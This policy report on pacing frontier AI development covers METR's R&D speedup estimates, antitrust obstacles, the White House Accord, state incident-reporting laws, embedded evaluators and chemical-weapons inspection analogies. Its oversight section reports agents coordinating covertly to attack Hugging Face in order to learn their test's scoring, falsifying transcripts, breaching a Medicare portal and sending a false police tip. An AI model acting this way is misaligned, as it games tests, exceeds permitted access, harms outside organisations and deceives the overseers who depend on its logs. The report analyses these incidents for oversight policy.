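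METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

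Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

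METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. Taken at face value, the estimate means Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help and at 2 times with it. At the doubled pace, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it previously made in 92. In fact, it delayed one pretraining run and continued the rest of its research.

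Competition restricts what the public can learn even from a company that invites inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The secrecy matters because the public and private accounts differed. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied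 a speedup of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it would determine whether a rule that took effect at 2 applied.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

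### How competition wears a promise away

Customers can move to a rival with a better model, and so can researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems. Investors then see slower growth. Anthropic has had public shareholders to consider since it listed on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay appeared.

How much a company gives up by pausing depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A pause also gives up more progress when research is faster. At METR's estimated pace, a six-week stop loses as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have before.

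An example with invented numbers shows how this changes a company's choice. Suppose that when one of four companies slows down, it loses 3 units, and the added safety is worth 1 unit to each of the four. If all four slow down, each gains 4 and loses 3, so each is better off by 1. A company that slows down alone gains 1 and loses 3, so it is worse off by 2. If the other three slow down, the fourth gains 3 by carrying on and only 1 by joining them, so the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

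Conditional promises can change this result. If the other three companies will slow down only while all four do, the fourth ends the arrangement by refusing and gains nothing, so joining is the better choice. For this to work, each company must be able to see what the others are doing and be committed to slowing down when they do.

The safety frameworks that companies published in 2025 contained only half of such a promise. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, made the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which followed in April, said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would make the adjustment public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy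 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the overall risk.

Each clause is defensible on its own, since a company that keeps expensive safeguards while its rivals drop them may lose its position without making anyone much safer. Together, the clauses are fragile, because one careless release could give several companies grounds to relax at once. They also let a company do less when its rivals do, without requiring it to match rivals that do more.

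Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 3 of its policy withdrew the company's unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The November pledges are therefore a partial return to acting alone, nine months after the company gave up a stronger promise.

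### The antitrust problem

Companies could protect themselves by promising to slow down together, but US law treats an agreement between competitors differently from a decision by one company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers can leave a company that improves its product more slowly, but they have no better alternative if all the leading companies agree to do so.

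Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made this argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other paying users too, and want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

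In that essay Amodei had asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

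The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down alone, lobby for regulation or ask for an exemption. An agreement is hard for them to prove, because US courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as an agreement without further evidence, and a general statement in favour of pacing does not set a specific speed. But the plaintiffs can point to a disclosure by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports him saying that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

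If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition would endanger public safety and that engineers could therefore restrict competitive bidding. An agreement to share test methods would be much easier to defend than one to delay better products.

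By the autumn, a waiver looked unlikely. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, but Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting one for such powerful companies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

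Many lawyers think the companies can do a lot without an antitrust exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise finds several existing ways for companies to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

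Guidance would help most with sharing safety information, where the companies mainly need reassurance. It would help less with an agreement on speed, because private plaintiffs can still sue over conduct that a regulator has decided to tolerate. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other. It would also remove the disadvantage of slowing down first. The plaintiffs do not object to such a law, and a treaty that each state wrote into its own law would extend the waiting period to companies abroad.

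### Too little, or too much

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the pledge is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point when Anthropic can no longer stop its systems. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, a generous estimate because it assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting period unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally.

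The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate what the proposals would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, which carry wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, proposed for law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
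| 14 days, adopted by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer waiting period apply if it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. Those for the shorter one apply if Anthropic maintains it throughout the acceleration. The six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The waiting period has more effect because, unlike the pretraining delay, it slows the process by which each AI model helps to build the next.

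Lifland welcomes the 14 days as practice, but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would have US companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

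He and Amodei differ mainly over how much time alignment research needs. If it needs a year or two, much of that time could come from US companies using up their lead and from restricting China's access to chips. If it needs a decade, no domestic measure will be enough. There is no agreed way to tell in advance which of them is right, which is a reason to seek an agreement early, since negotiations can also take years.

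Opponents of slowing down worry that any delay gives rivals an advantage. Trump, who wants to preserve the US lead, has suggested that strong regulation would drive the companies into bankruptcy. Amodei shares part of the concern about rivals. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he supports tighter export controls so that the United States can be careful without falling behind.

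Whether American companies can slow down without losing their lead over Chinese models depends on the size of that lead. Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period proposed for law would delay automated research by about two months, which is a sixth to a third of that lead. Asia Society cites lower estimates of two or three months, in which case the delay would use up most or all of the lead. The objection is therefore weak against Anthropic's 14 days and much stronger against a long waiting period that binds only American companies.

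### Testing the race to the top

Amodei responds to those who want Anthropic to stop by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can improve the whole industry, which he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, it shows that the practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers then spreads it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few do so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field.

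Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what candidates care about.

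The record supports Amodei on measures that cause little delay. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks within nine months. OpenAI matched the promise on embedded evaluators within a day, and the White House later backed similar steps for the whole industry. Measures that could make a company fall behind its competitors have fared worse. Clauses that allow companies to relax their frameworks spread along with the frameworks, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training. While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

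The 14-day wait is a harder test of the race to the top than the evaluators were, because it takes time away from the research that keeps a company ahead. Amodei announced it only on 30 November, so it is too early to tell whether rivals will follow. If OpenAI and Google adopt a wait of their own, and keep to it when one of them falls behind, the race to the top will have produced a restraint that companies accept even though it slows their research. If they don't, Anthropic will have to choose between losing research time alone and dropping the wait.

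## Oversight inside AI companies: the 2026 agent incidents and the White House Accord

A company that promises to slow down, or whose government agrees to limits in a treaty, has to know what its own systems are doing. Three incidents in 2026 showed that this knowledge can be incomplete. In each, AI agents acted on other organisations' computers while a company was testing them or using them internally, and outsiders learned the facts weeks or months later.

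### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that from 8 July about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The agents' main aim appears to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

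Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, sixteen days after the period they studied ended, and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out, so they spent six days there in all.

The company gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. These were too long to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Inspectors who rely on logs therefore need logs that the monitored system cannot alter.

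OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of how it noticed the attack and how well it responded, and Wijk and colleagues did not check that account.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some people at OpenAI saw the risk, but their warnings did not change what the company did.

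METR has since said that a fuller inquiry should ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The commenter thought that if companies refuse, legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory for incidents above a set severity.

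### A health portal and a police website

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Officials could examine the portal, but only OpenAI held the records that might explain why its agent had accessed it.

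The breach was one of many. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had disclosed by 16 October, most from May or June.

Anthropic published its own findings on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

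In one of these cases, in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They had received the tip at once, but it was marked as spam, and they had no way to recognise it as an AI incident.

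The model responsible was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model that Anthropic released in October 2025. A reporting rule limited to frontier models would not have covered it. Cheaper models also make monitoring harder, because a company can run many more of them at once and each produces records that somebody has to check.

Better security will help only up to a point. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. It cites researchers who doubt that stronger security controls alone can prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

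### What a government can honestly declare

Many treaties rely on declarations, in which each state reports what it has and what it has done. An AI declaration would have the same gaps as the companies' own reporting, and a state might declare no incidents only because nobody had noticed one. Suppose a treaty in force in June had required the United States to tell its partners within three days of learning that an American AI system had entered a foreign government's computers. If OpenAI had not told the US government until September, the government could have complied with the treaty and still left Australia uninformed all summer.

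Reporting deadlines reduce delay less than they seem to, because they usually run from the day the company discovers the incident. If a company takes 80 days to notice a breach, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 3 reduces the total delay from 95 days to 83. Halving the detection time would save 40 days. A treaty meant to give early warning therefore has to set standards for how companies monitor their agents, and someone has to test whether the monitoring works.

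### The White House Accord

The US government responded to the incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

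1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
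4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The design resembles financial auditing. The New York Times reported that staff warnings at OpenAI stopped with an executive, and a board committee in direct contact with the auditor gives such warnings another route to the board. But the reports stay within the company, and none of the four layers gives the government, the public or another country a right to see them.

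The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no regulatory requirement now. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

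The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors up to a month before the standards for the audits are set.

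That order matters because there are few alternatives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Good results on alignment tests are also hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. No audit can yet establish whether a model is safe, but an auditor can establish whether a company keeps complete logs and follows up its alerts, which would have been useful to know in June.

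A company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty under the Accord, and no agency is responsible for enforcing it. The administration can put pressure on companies in other ways. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models earlier in 2026 under an export control order. It also criticises the government's system for examining models before release, which had no published criteria or defined timelines and which the White House intended to keep secret. This power can stop a company, but other countries cannot rely on it as enforcement because they cannot know when Washington will use it.

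### Binding rules in the states and in Congress

Several American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the two laws with a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

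| Measure | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An external auditor, who reports to the company's board | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
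| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | In effect from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions against third parties | Most measures 18 months after passage |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines apply to critical safety incidents, of which SB 53 lists four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially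 higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Medicare breach and the false police tip would probably fall outside all four. The Hugging Face attack might qualify as deception, since the agents falsified transcripts, but only if OpenAI decided that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each company is therefore the first to judge whether it has to report.

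European law has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that an incident without physical damage may not trigger the act's reporting duty. The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure as serious incidents. The guidelines matter because only the Commission enforces these rules, but the guidelines are easier to change or challenge than the act.

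SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. In the deterrence condition G < p × L, a fine of that size adds almost nothing to L. Lawsuits may add more. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

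The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. A penalty for knowing breaches gives companies a reason not to look for problems, and the Act would remove that reason if liability did not depend on what the company knew. But damages depend on the harm done. The direct effects in Australia were minor and a spam filter could deal with the false tip, so a court might award little for either incident, even though both revealed a fault that could do serious damage elsewhere.

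Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the draft with two other federal proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

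Other proposals focus on what information the government receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a US advocacy group, would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research and how much human oversight remained, and report any material change within four business days. These reports would give a government some of the information it needs for a declaration, and regular filings would make it obvious if a developer suddenly stopped reporting. OpenAI has also said it wants federal rules. Its June blueprint, discussed in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), would build a national framework from recent and pending state laws.

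### Protecting the people who know

Employees may know about a problem that their company has missed or chosen not to report. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection covers warnings about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the company's response to the person who used it, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

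The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across an agent's unauthorised message board would have to rely on general employment law. An outside evaluator, who is not an employee, would most likely have to do the same. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover a wider group, including independent contractors.

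Neither measure was designed for treaties. SB 53 would not protect a California employee's report to a foreign government or an international inspector that the company was breaking an agreement, and the report might disclose trade secrets. A treaty could require each state to let employees report to the inspectors directly. This would cost little compared with inspections, and a company that planned to cheat would have reason to fear that anyone who had to take part might report it.

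### Testing embedded evaluators

Unlike whistleblowers, who come forward only when something has gone badly wrong, embedded evaluators are meant to look all the time. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, as Amodei had committed to a month earlier. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, on company hardware and in company offices.

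Such access can help treaty partners learn of breaches the company has noticed, but on its own it doesn't reveal those the company has missed. In the earlier example, the company noticed 80% of breaches but its government's treaty partners learned of only 30%. An evaluator who saw everything the company had noticed, and could tell the treaty partners directly, would raise p to as much as 0.8. If the company noticed only 40% of breaches, the same evaluator could not raise p above 0.4 without finding other breaches independently. Evaluators therefore need to test the company's monitoring as well as read its results. METR has done some of this at OpenAI and Anthropic by testing their internal systems for monitoring agents for weaknesses.

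Evaluators also need skill to make good use of their access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stresses evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a scale of assurance that runs from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A treaty between rivals would need assurance near the top of that scale. METR has so far assumed in its reviews that the company mostly cooperates.

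Evaluators' independence is harder to secure than their access. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepted free model use worth roughly $400,000 for the OpenAI inquiry. Independence is harder to establish for Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because the consulting firm announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

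Evaluators who need a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it doesn't pay them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

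Dependence has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and found significant problems with a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a non-public document with an internal review, some monitoring results and the survey questions, so METR could assess the case in ways that readers of the public report alone could not.

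Terms of publication have varied from one inquiry to the next. The review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, took place under an older arrangement, while the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which METR thinks has roughly doubled, gave the evaluators far more to see:

| METR's inquiry | What the evaluators saw | The company's rights over the text | What the company removed |
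|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact any non-public information | Some figures; all but 30 direct excerpts of agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto publication | Nothing |
| Anthropic's research speed, November | Extensive internal data over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

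The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a report by an evaluator who saw little sensitive material contains little to redact. The inquiry with the weakest right to publish appeared without redactions, while the one with the deepest access had most of its best evidence redacted. A veto is still worse than redaction, because a company can use it to suppress an unfavourable finding without leaving any sign that the finding existed.

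For the November assessment, METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were uncertain how to combine them. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

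### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic argues in its defence that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions where they can. The case for confidentiality is stronger for AI research than for most trade secrets, because revealing which methods had doubled a company's pace of research would help rivals match that pace. A publication meant to reveal the danger could therefore increase it.

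The defence justifies withholding methods better than it justifies withholding conclusions. The public version of Anthropic's August report, for instance, was more reassuring than the private version about how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The less reassuring wording would not have given competitors a method to copy.

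Cotra objects more broadly that researchers cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Standards in other fields grew out of evidence that many people could examine and dispute, and six evaluators bound by confidentiality cannot reproduce that process. One compromise is to give the public the conclusions and the reasons for any redaction, and to give the evidence to a regulator who can share it with other experts. The Accord does not provide for this. ARI's confidential filings would provide part of it, as would *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*.

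*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens. Examiners with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back. But the US government has few people who can do METR's work, and a company may volunteer less information when the law requires it to admit examiners than when it chooses to.

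### Can a treaty rest on audited development?

Martin and Kelly's model in Just Security assumes that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. The events of 2026 support this assumption for constraints on what a company does. An auditor with METR's access could establish whether a company had run a required test, waited 14 days before using a new model in research, or kept its agents off the live internet. These are facts about dates, permissions and records, and to hide a breach, a company would need to falsify records in several systems or involve many employees.

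The claim is weaker for rules about results. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR was still too unsure of the speedup to say whether the company would have met a treaty cap of 2. The incidents also show that an audit of records will miss behaviour that the company never recorded or whose records an agent falsified. Drafters who adopt this oversight model should therefore choose rules about procedures wherever they can, and leave wide margins around any rule about capability.

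Domestic audits also have to persuade foreign governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to protect a system's security and its owner's proprietary information, and METR's assessment did so. But Chinese officials would see an American nonprofit that an American company had invited in, reporting conclusions after the company had removed the main evidence for them. American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese equivalent. An audit could persuade both governments only if each had a say in choosing the auditors and some way to test their evidence, as states have when international inspectors visit commercial plants under arms treaties.

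## Commercial secrets in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial factories, and the owners can protect their trade secrets during the visit. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspectors. States spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for it, and in 2001 the United States rejected the result, partly to protect its drug and biotechnology companies.

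### How inspectors check an ordinary chemical plant

Many of the chemicals that go into weapons also go into pesticides, inks and plastics, so the CWC cannot simply ban them. It sorts them into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as the nerve agent sarin, and close relatives with almost no lawful use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and Schedule 2 falls in between. Plants that make none of these can still come under the treaty because their equipment is versatile enough to make weapons chemicals, according to UK government (2016) guidance.

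Each state collects figures from its companies and declares the relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part VIII*, sets the amounts for Schedule 3. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part IX*, sets them for organic chemicals, meaning carbon compounds, that appear on none of the lists:

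| What the plant makes in a year | The state declares it above | Inspectors can visit above |
|---|---|---|
| A Schedule 3 chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The rules in the middle row are stricter than those in the last because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. States report output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor would learn little from them.

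The OPCW picks sites from these categories partly at random and gives at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors normally have 24 hours to check that the plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can take samples but can see records only if the host state agrees that this would help.

A country has to accept only three such visits a year plus a number equal to 5% of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. That means eight visits for a country with 100 sites and 20 for one with 1,000. If the OPCW chose evenly among 1,000 sites, each would have a 2% chance of a visit in any year and about an 18% chance over ten years. Even if every visit caught every breach, the penalty would have to be 50 times the gain to deter a company that looked only one year ahead. Routine inspection therefore works best on companies that have little to gain from cheating.

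### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine visits cover only the plants a state has declared. A member that suspects a breach elsewhere can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part X*, the host may learn which site will be inspected as little as 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the team there. The two sides may then argue for another 72 hours about where the site's boundary runs, so the inspectors may not get inside until 108 hours after landing. In the slowest case in the Bureau of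 Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), the inspection ends 192 hours, or eight days, after the team arrives.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access rules, which let the host hide secrets as long as it answers the accusation. Suppose a company makes a pesticide by a secret process and a foreign government accuses it of making sarin. The company can remove papers, cover its control panels and log off its computers. It can also insist that any sample analysis show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. Testing a wipe from inside a reactor would then show whether sarin had been there without revealing anything about the pesticide.

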